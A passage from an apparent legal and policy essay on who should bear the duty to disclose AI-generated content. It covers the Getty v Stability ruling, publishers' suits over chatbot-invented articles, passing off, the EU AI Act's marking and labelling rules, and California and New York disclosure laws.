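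The judge rejected the comparison. Stability could have filtered the watermarked photographs out of the training data, and it gave the public access to the model. She accepted the evidence of Professor Farid, an expert witness, that a person painting in Photoshop controls every pixel, while the user of an image generator at some point presses a button and loses control of the result. Both sides agreed that nobody wants a watermark on their picture. She therefore found it very difficult to say that users had any control over when one appeared. Terms that made users wholly responsible for their images did not change who actually had control.

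Her reasoning also covered some models that people downloaded and ran on their own computers. Stability had less control over those users than over customers of its online service, but it had trained the later versions and written the code, so releasing them did not end its responsibility. However, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the judge held Stability not responsible for the release of an early version on certain platforms. When several developers are involved, a court therefore has to establish who released which version, and where.

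In its statement on the ruling, Getty Images (2025) said that responsibility for trademarks in the output lies with the model provider. That is fair for unwanted marks, but the judge thought that consumers' view of who was responsible might depend on whether they had deliberately sought the image. She distinguished stray watermarks from violent or pornographic pictures that users request. On that reasoning, a subscriber who asks for a column "by" a named columnist is in a much worse position than one whose app adds the name without being asked.

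Getty succeeded in part on two trademark grounds and failed on a third, which concerned harm to its reputation and unfair advantage. The judge found no evidence that anyone had changed their economic behaviour, and thought that users would probably throw the spoiled images away. Those findings would also have made it hard to prove damage in passing off, but she did not decide that claim. Getty had said the passing-off claim would succeed or fail with the trademark claim, neither side fully argued the point about confusion after the sale, and neither accepted her invitation to say more.

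The High Court dealt with the consequences in a further ruling on 16 December 2025, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). Stability had given a voluntary undertaking and had already retired every version of the models concerned. The judge refused Stability permission to appeal on trademarks but let Getty appeal on the copyright question of whether the model itself can be an "infringing copy". Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal hearing, due in 2026. Getty's appeal does not concern the finding about responsibility for the watermarks.

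### Invented articles under real mastheads

American publishers have made a similar complaint about text. In its December 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, The New York Times said a model had invented a Times article, with a date and a headline, linking orange juice to a form of cancer. The newspaper claimed trademark dilution, the weakening of a famous mark. Dow Jones and the New York Post made similar allegations against Perplexity, an AI search company, in 2024.

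In February 2025 a group of publishers including Condé Nast, The Atlantic and the Guardian sued Cohere, a Canadian developer. In one of their examples, a user asked for a Guardian article about survivors of the attack on the Nova music festival in Israel, and Cohere's system produced a text under the Guardian's name that confused the attack with a mass shooting in Nova Scotia. In November 2025 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss the trademark claims but did not decide whether readers were confused.

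*Dastar* is a smaller obstacle here than in the own-name case because the publishers accuse Cohere of putting their names on its own text, which is passing off in the ordinary sense, rather than of taking credit for their journalism. The developer is also an obvious defendant, since its product wrote the words and attached the name, and the user had asked for a real article. Sookman expects disputes over marks in AI output to spread to other generative services, and possibly to search engines.

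An "AI-generated" label would do little to help these publishers, because people using a chatbot generally know that they are using one. Their mistake is believing that the Guardian published the chatbot's text, and the remedy is to stop attaching the Guardian's name to text it did not publish.

### Could "human-made" belong to a class of traders?

The own-name case still lacks a claimant, and the extended form of passing off is the most likely to provide one. It protects a description that several traders share. In 1960 the champagne houses stopped a company from selling "Spanish Champagne" in England, although no single house owned the word. The House of Lords confirmed the principle in *Warnink v Townend* (1979), in which a Dutch maker of advocaat, a liqueur of eggs and spirits, sued a competitor for selling a cheaper mixture of dried egg and Cyprus sherry as "Old English Advocaat".

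In *Getty*, the High Court quoted Lord Diplock's list of requirements for passing off from *Warnink*. A trader must make a misrepresentation in the course of trade to customers or ultimate consumers. Injury to another trader's business or goodwill must be a reasonably foreseeable result, and damage must have happened or be likely. The list does not require the injured trader to be the only owner of the goodwill, so in principle any established human writer could sue a person who sold machine-written books as "human-made".

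The description does not have to signify luxury. In 2010 the Court of Appeal protected "vodka" against Vodkat, a weaker drink that was only partly vodka. Cheap AI books that compete with human-written ones by claiming to be human-written resemble Vodkat fairly closely, and they would similarly mislead buyers who care about the difference.

Unlike vodka, "human-made" has no legal definition. A novelist who uses a spelling checker presumably qualifies, but it is unclear whether one who asks a chatbot for a plot and then writes every sentence does. The size of the class is also a problem. Lord Diplock warned that the larger the class of traders sharing a term, the harder it is to show that the term denotes a product with recognisable qualities, and human writers range from very good to very bad. The term has also had little time to acquire goodwill, because until a few years ago nobody needed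 to say that a person had written a column. A certification scheme with a clear definition could gradually change this.

Even if the term "human-made" became protectable, that protection would not cover most undisclosed AI writing. The subscriber in the own-name case, for example, put their name on a column but did not call it "human-made". A court might find that a byline implies a human author, since misrepresentations can be implied. But readers have long accepted bylines on ghostwritten work, so a byline reliably implies only that the named person stands behind the text.

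The likely defendant would be whoever sold the work under the false description, usually the subscriber or the magazine. A developer would also be a likely defendant if its app put a "written by a human" badge on generated text. The claimants would have to be writers with businesses of their own. In 1999 the Court of Appeal held that members of Chocosuisse, the Swiss chocolate makers' association, could sue over the phrase "Swiss chocolate", but the association could not because it had no chocolate business. A writers' union presumably could not sue either, for the same reason.

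In English law, the two wrongs divide responsibility for AI output as follows.

| | False attribution | Passing off |
|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | The person falsely named, whether or not they trade on their name | A trader with goodwill in the name, or any trader who shares a protected description |
| Who is liable | Anyone who publishes, exhibits, performs or deals in the work under the false name | The trader who makes the misrepresentation, or who supplies an instrument of deception |
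| Required knowledge | None for issuing copies or exhibiting; knowledge or reason to believe for performance, online publication and dealing | None for the misrepresentation itself; intention matters if an instrument is not inherently deceptive |
| Remedy | Injunction and damages | Injunction, and damages or the defendant's profits |
| Borrowed-name case | The magazine; a subscriber who publishes under the name; the developer if its product attaches the name | The magazine; a subscriber who sells the column as the columnist's; the developer if its product supplies the name or exists to impersonate people |
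| Own-name case | Nobody | Nobody for a plain byline; possibly the seller, if "human-made" becomes a protected description and the seller uses it falsely |

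## The case for putting the duty on developers

The law of passing off applies to developers only in unusual cases, such as an app that supplies a real columnist's byline. An ordinary chatbot is not an instrument of deception, so a general duty on developers has to come from legislation, which the EU and California have both passed. The argument for such legislation starts with what the developer knows when the text is generated.

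When a subscriber uses a writing app to generate a column on rent control for a magazine, the company behind the app knows that a machine produced the words. The magazine has to rely on the subscriber's account of how the column was written, and readers have to rely on the magazine's. The company can also add a machine-readable mark automatically, which editors, social networks and readers can all use instead of asking the subscriber.

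Developers have little commercial reason to mark their output voluntarily. Fábrega and colleagues expect developers to think that disclosure discourages use of their tools, and note that OpenAI reportedly left a watermark out of ChatGPT in 2024 partly because usage might fall. A developer that marks its output risks losing customers to one that does not, and a rule that binds all developers removes most of that risk.

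### Detection as a condition of release

Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) make this case in detail in *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms*. The twelve authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both prominent AI researchers. They propose that a company developing a foundation model (a large general-purpose model like the one behind ChatGPT) for public use should have to demonstrate a reliable detector for the model's output before release. Anyone could then use the detector for free.

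They start from readers' needs. An employer reading a contractor's report wants to know how much work went into it, and a patient wants to know whether the doctor checked the advice for the errors that language models make. A social media moderator wants to know whether a post is part of a mass campaign, since a model can write personalised messages by the thousand. The group had earlier claimed a general right to know whether a person or a machine made something. Here they make a narrower argument by comparison with food labelling, where shoppers have no universal right to know what is in their food but some of their needs justify specific rules.

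This partly explains why chatbots might call for disclosure when ghostwriters never have. The paper also mentions a teacher assessing an essay, but the teacher would object just as much if the student's older brother had written it. The moderator's case is stronger because the problem there is scale.

Knott and colleagues then ask who can meet these needs. Labels from the people who spread AI content are useful, but readers cannot count on those people to obey the law. Software that guesses from the finished text whether AI wrote it will become less accurate as models write more like humans, and OpenAI's experience with the classifier it withdrew in 2023 fits that prediction. Reliable detection therefore depends on changes to the generator, which only the company that builds it can make.

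Instead of watermarking its model's output, a developer could keep a private log of everything the model generates and compare any submitted text with the log, as a plagiarism checker does. Early research suggested that paraphrasing defeats a log less easily than it defeats a watermark. But the company would then hold a copy of everything its customers had generated, which many of them would dislike far more than a hidden pattern of words.

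Knott and colleagues want the law to require a reliable detector but leave the method open. They expect an arms race, so a developer would have to show that its detector works against the evasion methods then in use. They leave the acceptable error rate to whoever interprets the law, which is a big decision because the acceptable rate depends on how the detector is used. A detector that wrongly flags one human text in a hundred might be tolerable for a moderator looking for coordinated campaigns, but a teacher who relied on it would eventually accuse an honest student.

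### What Article 50(2) requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act comes close to the Knott proposal. Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and ensure that people can detect the content as artificial. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, treat marking and detection as separate duties, so a watermark that nobody can check for does not comply. Providers must meet both duties by the time they put a system on the market but, unlike under the Knott proposal, do not have to prove anything to a regulator first.

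The duty applies to providers inside and outside the EU, whether their systems are free or paid. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Act requires the technical solution to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. For the rent-control column, an effective solution lets people find out that the text came from AI. With a reliable one, the detector can tell the unaltered text from human writing, and with a robust one, it still can after ordinary edits or a deliberate attempt to remove the mark. An interoperable solution works across different companies' systems. Providers have to meet these requirements only as far as is technically feasible, taking account of cost and the state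 of the art. The Commission treats feasibility as objective, so a small company cannot argue that compliance is infeasible because it lacks the staff.

The EU requires providers to mark AI-generated output whatever its use, which answers the common objection that developers cannot know how people will use it. Someone who puts a deepfake of a relative on a family Christmas card does not have to label it, but the provider must still mark the picture. This is tolerable because the mark is invisible and does not inconvenience the card's recipients. A compulsory visible label on every output would be much harder to defend, which is a good reason for developer rules to rely on machine-readable marks.

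The mark also records how the content was made, not who asked for it, which avoids some of the anonymity problems that duties on users raise. The Commission holds that providers should not process information about the content's creator for marking purposes. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, was not satisfied that the second draft of the industry code would ensure this. It argued that companies would disagree about what counts as personal data in signed metadata and would behave inconsistently without explicit guidance.

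Even a developer that knows its system produced a text can be unsure whether it had to mark it. Article 50(2) exempts standard editing and changes that do not substantially alter what the user supplied. The Commission treats grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing and translation as exempt, but summaries need a mark, as do paraphrases that change a text's style, structure and meaning. The same chatbot does all of these, often in one conversation.

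An over-cautious mark could hurt an honest writer. Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* reports Anthropic's warning that its mark is "not fully conclusive", because Claude's output can carry it even when the ideas or text came from somewhere else. A columnist who writes every paragraph and asks Claude to tighten the prose might therefore submit a marked column, and an editor would be wrong to treat the mark as proof that AI wrote it.

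### The Code of Practice and its 200-token line

Article 50(2) does not specify a technique, but a voluntary code published on 10 June 2026 does. Six independent experts drafted the code, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate, so signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance.

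The law firm Gleiss Lutz explains that the Code assumes no single technique currently meets all four of the Act's requirements. Images, audio and video must therefore carry both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Logging, Knott and colleagues' alternative, is only an optional supplement.

Orrick's *Transparency Obligations for AI-Generated Content* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes two kinds of text. "Containerised" text sits inside a file that can hold metadata, such as a PDF or a Word document, and needs both a watermark and signed metadata. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply on a screen, has nowhere to put metadata. It needs only a watermark, which is compulsory above 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) even where it is less reliable. The eight-hundred-word column is well above that length, so it would carry a watermark if the app displayed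 it in a chat window, and signed metadata too if the subscriber downloaded it as a Word file.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Code requires developers to watermark very short text. Orrick concludes that it does not, whereas Gleiss Lutz reads the Code as still requiring a watermark but with looser reliability standards. The difference affects product reviews, social media posts and scam messages, which are often shorter than 150 words. The European Commission's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), the first draft of the Code, had asked for advice on very short texts and software code because marking them would reduce their quality. The Commission's later guidelines exclude source code, single words and image captions. On Orrick's reading, a duty to disclose a short fake review would have to fall on somebody other than the developer.

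Critics have also said that watermarks make longer writing worse, but Uuk (2026), in *The Watermarking Era*, reports that experts reject this.

The Code also requires a free detector, with limited exceptions for heavy users of small companies' tools. The detector must give an understandable result and indicate whether it found metadata, a watermark or something else. IPTC (2026), the standards body for the news industry, notes that a developer can provide the detector as a public specification, as software or as an online service that other programs can call. Fact-checkers currently have to upload an image by hand to each company's tool. Under the Code, outsiders could build checkers that query all the tools automatically, including for images that have lost their metadata. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together.

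By 18 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the developers' section, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, but not Amazon, Midjourney, xAI or DeepSeek. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duty but must show compliance in another way, which regulators will assess individually, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

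The big developers have begun to change their products. Information Age reports that Anthropic will use a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID to watermark text from future Claude models, and will later extend this to earlier models. OpenAI has told users that it plans to extend its marks to text. Both companies are expected to apply the changes worldwide, so the EU rule is likely to affect readers in countries without such a law.

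It is too early to judge how well providers comply. The duty began only in August, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). According to Ball (2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*), these systems included most of the chatbots and image generators that people used that summer. Providers do not have to mark content generated before August.

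### A mark that readers cannot see

A developer can comply fully with Article 50(2) even though a person who receives a marked picture in a group chat will learn nothing from the mark. Ball calls this "Machine-Only Transparency".

Article 50(5) of the Act appears to require more than an invisible mark, because people must receive the information clearly, at the latest when they first encounter the content. The European Commission reconciles this requirement with invisible marks by defining first exposure, where marks are invisible, as the moment when someone decides to verify the content and opens the detector. Most readers never do this. They will not check the rent-control column unless they suspect it, and even then they may not be able to, because the Code lets developers restrict detectors for free-form text to verified experts until the technology improves.

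Supporters of developer duties can fairly reply that others besides the reader need the mark. The verified experts include the media, so the magazine could check the column before printing it, when the subscriber's concealment matters most. A social network could read the marks automatically and attach a visible label. Large platforms have a separate duty under the EU's Digital Services Act to assess and reduce systemic risks such as disinformation, and the Commission expects the marks to help them do it. But the AI Act only encourages platforms to pass the information on and does not require magazines to check contributors' work, so a developer's mark leads to a visible label only if someone else decides to show one.

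In the borrowed-name case, even a visible detector result would be of limited use. Readers would learn that AI wrote the text, but they still couldn't tell whether the columnist had agreed to the byline, because the columnist might have used AI willingly.

### California's compulsory mark and optional label

California took a similar approach in its 2024 *California AI Transparency Act* (SB 942). The act applied to anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that was publicly accessible in the state and had more than a million monthly users. Developers had to put a machine-readable mark in the images, video and audio their systems made, identifying the developer, the system and its version, and the time of creation. They also had to offer users an optional visible label.

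That choice gives people who want to be open about using AI an easy way to do so, while people who want to conceal it can decline the label but not the mark. The Act also required a free detection tool that anyone could use to check a picture or recording and see its provenance data.

SB 942 used contracts to reach companies that licensed AI systems from developers. A developer had to require its licensees to preserve the system's ability to mark content, and had to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee had removed that ability. The state thus relied on large developers to enforce the requirement on smaller customers that the state would have had trouble finding itself.

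The Act would have done nothing about the rent-control column. Its definition of a generative AI system includes systems that produce text, but its duties cover only images, video, audio and combinations of them, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains. *SB 1000* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later amending bill, lists the harms behind the legislation as non-consensual deepfake pornography, scams and targeted political disinformation. Deepfake pornography depends on images, but scams and disinformation can be written, and the Act's duties do not cover them in that form.

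The terms described above are those of the original Act, which California has since amended. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), an amending statute with the same title, postponed the start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), it also added requirements that begin in stages through 2028. On 30 September 2026, the state enacted SB 1000, which took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that SB 1000 abolished the million-user threshold and rewrote the duties on detection, provenance and licensees.

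Removing SB 942's size threshold weakens one of the main arguments for regulating developers, that there are few of them. The law originally covered a small number of large companies. It now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system open to the public in California, apart from some exempt media products. The EU has no size threshold either, and about half of the Code's first 190 or so signatories were small, recently founded companies. A regulator can still find a small software company more easily than an anonymous subscriber, but can no longer expect to know every developer.

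### When an app runs on another company's model

Suppose the writing app has five employees and the company that developed its model is much larger. Lawmakers have to decide which of them must mark the column.

Knott and colleagues would put the duty on the larger company, which developed the model, and not on the app that uses it. The app's text comes from that model, so a detector built for the model would also work on the app's text. Regulators would have only a small number of companies to supervise.

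The EU puts the duty on the company that offers the app under its own name, because that makes it the provider. The European Commission confirms that Article 50 does not expressly apply to general-purpose models. A model maker owes the duty only for systems it offers itself, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Companies that give away open-weight models without building a complete system around them therefore do not owe it. A company that retrains another provider's system on new data and launches it under its own name becomes the provider of the new system, and the original provider stays responsible for the original one.

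This is awkward for the five employees, because a text watermark normally has to be added while the model is choosing its words, and a company that receives only the finished text has no control over that. The Commission lets the app company rely on a mark that the model maker has added, but the company must still be able to show that the mark complies. If it also relies on the model maker's detector, it must be able to show that the detector complies too. An app company that faces a fine will therefore prefer a supplier that marks its output, which puts commercial pressure on model makers to do so.

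The December 2025 draft of the Code took a more direct approach, addressing its recommendations to makers of general-purpose models as well as to system providers, according to JD Supra's article *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released*. In the final version, model makers may sign the developers' section voluntarily, and several of the largest have. That may be enough while they keep marking their output. If a model maker refused, an app company using its model would have to change supplier or risk the fine, while the model maker, the only company able to watermark the text properly, would have broken no rule in Article 50(2).

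Anyone can apply the EU's test, because the name on the product identifies the responsible company, without having to examine versions and releases as the court in *Getty* did. But there are far more apps than widely used models, and when an app fails to mark its output, a regulator has to pursue the company behind that app even if the fault lies with a model that hundreds of other apps also use.

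## The case for putting the duty on deployers

A mark from the app company can show that a machine produced the rent-control column, but not whether the column will mislead anyone. That depends on who reads it, whose name is on it and what kind of page it appears on. The subscriber might keep the text as notes for a debate, or a magazine might print it as the opinion of a well-known columnist. The publisher makes those choices, so supporters of deployer duties argue that it should also tell readers about the AI.

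According to the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, an AI-generated background in a feature film is unlikely to deceive, because audiences expect special effects, but heavy AI editing of the background in a news photograph may well do so. Because the same tool could produce both, a rule for developers has to treat them alike, while a rule for deployers can require a label on the photograph but not on the film.

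A magazine also has a reputation to protect and assets that a court can reach, and it is already held responsible for what it prints. In *Clark*, the *Evening Standard* was held liable for the misleading page, although Peter Bradshaw had written the parody. Germany's self-regulatory press council took a similar approach to AI. Deutscher Presserat's *Mit KI generierte Bilder müssen gekennzeichnet werden* (2023) records that the council reprimanded the magazine *LISA* for not labelling AI-generated pictures of the dishes in a special issue of 99 pasta recipes. The council applied its existing guideline on symbolic illustrations, so it needed no special rule about AI.

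### Who counts as the deployer

A deployer uses an AI system under its "authority", which the Commission interprets as taking responsibility for deciding to use the system and for how it is used, including what happens to the output. A deployer does not need technical control of the system, so a magazine that generates articles with ChatGPT is a deployer even though OpenAI runs the model.

When a journalist or designer uses AI on an employer's instructions, the employer is the deployer, so the employee has no separate duty to label the result. The employer is also the deployer when it brings in freelancers to operate the system on its behalf and under its control.

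In advertising, the duty to disclose falls on whoever decides to use AI. A client that leaves this decision to its agency is not a deployer, but a client that asks the agency for a synthetic celebrity probably is. Clients can avoid the duty by staying out of the production process, but the agency still has it.

The disclosure duty covers a company outside the EU if it foresees that people in the EU will see the content. The Commission considers posting a deep fake on the open internet enough to meet this condition.

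If one of the magazine's editors generates the rent-control column, the magazine is the deployer. If the magazine buys the column from a subscriber who generated it independently, the subscriber is the only deployer. In the second case, the Commission encourages the magazine to tell readers that the column is AI-generated, but the AI Act does not require it to.

### Pictures, voices and video

One of the two duties Article 50(4) gives deployers covers deep fakes. The Act limits these to images, audio and video that closely resemble a person or other living thing, an object, a place or an event, and that falsely appear authentic or truthful to somebody.

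The Commission says a deep fake can depict anything that could plausibly exist, including a realistic invented person, but not a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower. Intent to deceive is irrelevant. A synthetic version of a chief executive congratulating employees on the year's results counts as a deep fake, and so does an advert in which AI makes a product look better than it is.

The deployer has to consider the people likely to see the content, including children and older people who may be easier to fool, and cannot assume an average viewer. But it does not have to anticipate everyone who might later repost the content. A developer could not apply this test when its system generates the content, because the deployer has not yet chosen the audience.

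A deployer cannot rely on the developer's invisible watermark, because people must be able to notice the disclosure without a tool. The European Commission's Code of Practice provides a free icon based on the letters "AI", which a deployer might put in the top right corner of a picture. An audio deep fake needs a spoken notice at the start, with reminders in longer recordings where appropriate. In user tests, icons with a word such as "modified" were significantly clearer than those without one.

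If a deep fake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose it, but only in a way that does not spoil the work. An exhibition, for example, could put the notice in its leaflet. The Commission interprets "evidently" strictly, and a work that is both creative and informative needs the ordinary label. Advertising will seldom qualify for the lighter rule. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, cites the Commission's example of a teleshopping-style video with synthetic presenters, which does not qualify because its aim is to sell the product.

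### Text and the editorial exception

The other duty in Article 50(4) covers AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that a deployer publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. Text counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it, even behind a paywall. Informing the public includes sharing opinions as well as facts. Matters of public interest include politics, public health, consumer safety and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might reasonably debate.

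The rent-control column meets all three conditions. So would an AI summary of a newspaper's report on a town council decision, or a lifestyle website's AI-edited comparison of diets for people with a particular disease. The conditions would exclude an AI-generated fantasy novel, ordinary product descriptions, and a chatbot answer visible only to the person who asked.

A deployer need not label such text if a human has reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it, and if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

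The Commission expects a reviewer with relevant knowledge to examine the substance of the text deliberately and, at a minimum, to check the facts. Editorial control means that an editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. A spelling check, an automated review, a quick approval or an editorial policy that nobody applies to the text is not enough. If someone uses AI to make a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies.

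Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The identity and contact details of the responsible person or organisation must be easy to find, for instance in a magazine's masthead.

The Code lets established media companies rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories must adopt a policy, name the responsible person and describe the staff and procedures they use for review. They do not have to keep a record of each review.

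A magazine with real editorial control therefore never has to disclose that its text came from AI. In the own-name case, it could generate the column itself, have an editor check every claim about rents, and print it under the subscriber's name without a notice. If the subscriber generated the column, the same review appears to remove the subscriber's duty too, because the exception applies regardless of who reviewed the text.

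The subscriber may be able to meet both conditions without a magazine. A housing economist who asks a chatbot for a column, checks it properly and posts it on a professional blog with contact details seems to meet them. The Commission's example of a self-published book that needs a label is an AI-generated one on climate change that no competent person has reviewed, which suggests that a competent author's own review could be enough.

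The result is stranger in the borrowed-name case, because the exception does not mention bylines. A magazine could check every fact in the column, print it under the name of a columnist who had never seen it, and not have to label it as AI-generated. The Commission's minimum is a check on the accuracy of the content, and an editor can verify figures on rents without contacting the columnist, though a regulator might argue that a review was superficial if it failed to establish who wrote the column. The columnist would have to rely on the law of false attribution or passing off.

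If the magazine also used AI to produce a recording of the column in the columnist's voice, it would have to label the recording, because the editorial exception that lets it print the fact-checked column without a notice covers only text. The columnist's consent would not remove this duty, since the test for a deep fake depends on what listeners believe.

### New York's synthetic performers

New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) also puts the duty on the party using AI, but only in advertising. The law took effect on 9 June 2026 and requires a conspicuous disclosure when an advert contains a "synthetic performer", meaning a figure made with generative AI or other software to look like a human performer but not recognisable as any real one.

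That definition covers invented people, such as an AI-generated model wearing a real coat. It does not cover an AI copy of a famous actor, though New York has other laws on the use of a person's likeness. As in the own-name case, an advertiser who uses an invented model has not impersonated anyone and could mislead only the audience. The legislature was therefore willing to protect viewers even where no one would have a claim for false attribution.

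New York's synthetic performer law binds anyone who deals in a product or service and produces or creates an advert for it. The law firm Croke Fairchild, in *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026), concludes that this primarily means the brand, not its advertising agency. The EU's position is nearly the reverse, because the agency has the duty when the client leaves the use of AI to it.

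The brand must also have "actual knowledge" that the advert contains a synthetic performer. The original bill also counted the knowledge of the brand's agents and employees, but the legislature removed those words. A brand that never asks how its agency made an advert might therefore have no duty, and on Croke Fairchild's reading the agency would have none either. The firm advises clients to keep records of how they make adverts, but acknowledges that good records could give them the knowledge that triggers the duty.

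The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The statute does not define a violation, so a campaign that shows the same advert in a thousand places could count as one violation or a thousand. It also does not name an enforcer, although Croke Fairchild expects the state's attorney general to enforce it.

Newspapers, broadcasters, streaming services and other media that carry the adverts are exempt unless they also produce them. The original bill exempted media companies only if they corrected a violation within five days of written notice. The legislature dropped that condition, so a magazine can keep running an unlabelled advert after someone complains.

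The exemptions also cover audio adverts, adverts that use AI only to translate a real performer's words, and adverts for films, games and other expressive works, if the advert uses the synthetic performer in the same way as the work does.

### When the publisher does not know

Deployer duties work best when the publisher itself used the AI. A magazine that buys work from freelancers may know no more than its readers about how the work was written, and neither editors nor detectors can reliably identify AI-generated text.

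Tobitt's *Wired says 'AI-written' story did not have 'proper fact-check process'* describes how the technology magazine Wired published a feature about couples who marry in online spaces such as Minecraft, by a freelancer calling themselves Margaux Blanchard. The editing went smoothly, and the magazine became suspicious only when the writer could not supply the details its payment system needed and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. An editor then ran the article through two AI detectors, and both rated it as likely human-written. Wired found that the story was an AI fabrication by looking closely at its details. TheWrap's *Publications Including Wired, Business Insider Take Down Apparently Fake Articles* reports that six British and American publications carried the byline.

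Even after an investigation, a publisher may have only a strong suspicion that AI generated a piece of work. In *We Got Hosed* (3 December 2026), The Martello Journal apologised for publishing work it was "very confident" AI had generated. The contributor denied it, and the journal withheld the contributor's name because it did not consider itself expert enough to judge.

EU law does not punish Wired or the Martello for being deceived, since neither would be the deployer of an AI system that a contributor used independently. That is fair to the publishers, but it leaves the duty with a contributor who wants to hide the use of AI and may be using a false name.

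Lawmakers could instead make publishers liable for undisclosed AI use whether or not they knew about it, as section 84 does for printed copies with a false byline. But a publisher can check a byline by phoning the named person, whereas a contributor who has concealed AI use has a strong reason to lie when asked. Strict liability would probably encourage magazines to stop accepting work from unknown writers, many of whom write honestly.

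A contract with contributors is a milder remedy. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), an audit that flagged AI text in about 9% of recent American newspaper articles, recommended that opinion editors collect a statement about AI use with each submission. A false statement would at least give the publication a legal claim against a contributor it could locate.

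### Whether the exception swallows the rule

Almost every established newspaper and magazine can claim to have editors, so the editorial exception could exempt most of the professional press. The label would then be compulsory mainly for websites that publish AI text without reading it, and their owners are among the least likely to comply. Readers also cannot infer much from a missing label, because an unlabelled article might be human-written, AI-written and properly checked, or AI-written in breach of the law.

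The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026), considers the bar for the exception high. As written it is, but proving that a publisher has failed to meet it is difficult. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, reports that one person was writing more than 50 stories a day for the business news site, which leaves less than ten minutes per story in an eight-hour day. Unless colleagues shared the checking, it is hard to see how anyone could examine the substance of each one. But the Code does not require a record of individual reviews, so a European regulator would have to establish a lack of review from a publisher's general procedures, and few publishers are as conspicuous as Quartz.

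Supporters of the exception reply that readers need somebody to be responsible for a text more than they need to know how it was written. *Redaktionen auch für KI-generierte Inhalte ethisch verantwortlich* (Deutscher Presserat, 2024) reports that the German Press Council amended the preamble of its press code to make newsrooms responsible for everything they publish, however they produce it, and decided that a labelling duty for AI text was unnecessary. Under that approach, a newspaper that prints a quotation invented by a chatbot is still responsible for it.

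Wired's experience supports the reply. The magazine admitted that it published the Blanchard article without a proper fact-check or a final edit by a senior editor. A fact-checker who tried to contact the people in the article would probably have discovered that they did not exist, whether a person or an AI had invented them. The exception also gives publishers who want to avoid the label a reason to check their facts.

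But this defence does not fit the Code's stated purpose for the label, which is to tell people that content is artificial, not whether it is trustworthy. Editing can make a chatbot's column more trustworthy, but a chatbot still wrote it. Article 50(4) therefore does not help someone who wants to pay for human writing when they buy a carefully edited magazine. If readers are entitled to know the origin of a text, an exception for reviewed text makes little sense, and the stricter rule for deep fakes is the better model. If they are entitled only to text that someone has checked and will answer for, the exception is sound, and the label is mainly a warning that nobody has done so.

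## The case for putting the duty on users

When a magazine unknowingly buys a rent-control column written by a chatbot, any duty to disclose under EU law rests with the chatbot subscriber who sold it. Supporters of user duties think the duty belongs there, and many would extend it to hobbyists who give such columns away.

### The person who makes the claim

When a subscriber puts a name on text from an AI app and sends it to an editor, the subscriber makes the false statement, because the app company supplied the words without a name. A company that makes pens is not liable for a forged signature, and English law treats an ordinary chatbot in much the same way. Its developer is not liable for false attribution, and the product is not an instrument of deception.

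The subscriber also knows the most about how the column was made. Only they can tell the editor that AI wrote the first draft and a person checked the rent figures. Those details are more useful to an editor than a watermark, which can usually show only that AI was involved.

A duty on users also covers content that developers' marks miss. Someone running an open-weight model at home may not be using any company's app, and a fake product review can be too short to watermark reliably. In both cases, the user knows that AI generated the text.

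Several people interviewed for *Signals of Provenance* (2025) thought creators were mainly responsible for disclosure, and one said that "ultimately you are responsible for whatever you put out there". Others wanted platforms to share the responsibility because some creators will not disclose.

In *On Content Creators’ Duty to Disclose AI Generated Content*, the Cambridge political theorist William Chan examines two arguments that people who post on services such as Instagram and TikTok have a duty to disclose AI-generated content. The "Argument from Regulatory Compliance" is that existing rules on AI and data already impose obligations of transparency, accountability and copyright on users, and that these imply a duty to disclose. The "Argument from Risk Avoidance" is that undisclosed AI content can damage the interests of viewers, platforms and creators, and cause wider social harm. Chan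 weighs the strengths and weaknesses of both without rejecting the duty, and mainly argues that neither set of concerns can be met until it is clear exactly how creators should disclose.

The compliance argument has weakened since the European Commission decided that the AI Act does not cover hobbyists who post deep fakes. The risk argument depends on labels that work, not on current law. *Clark* supports Chan's emphasis on method, because the *Evening Standard* named the true author of its parody every week and still misled readers.

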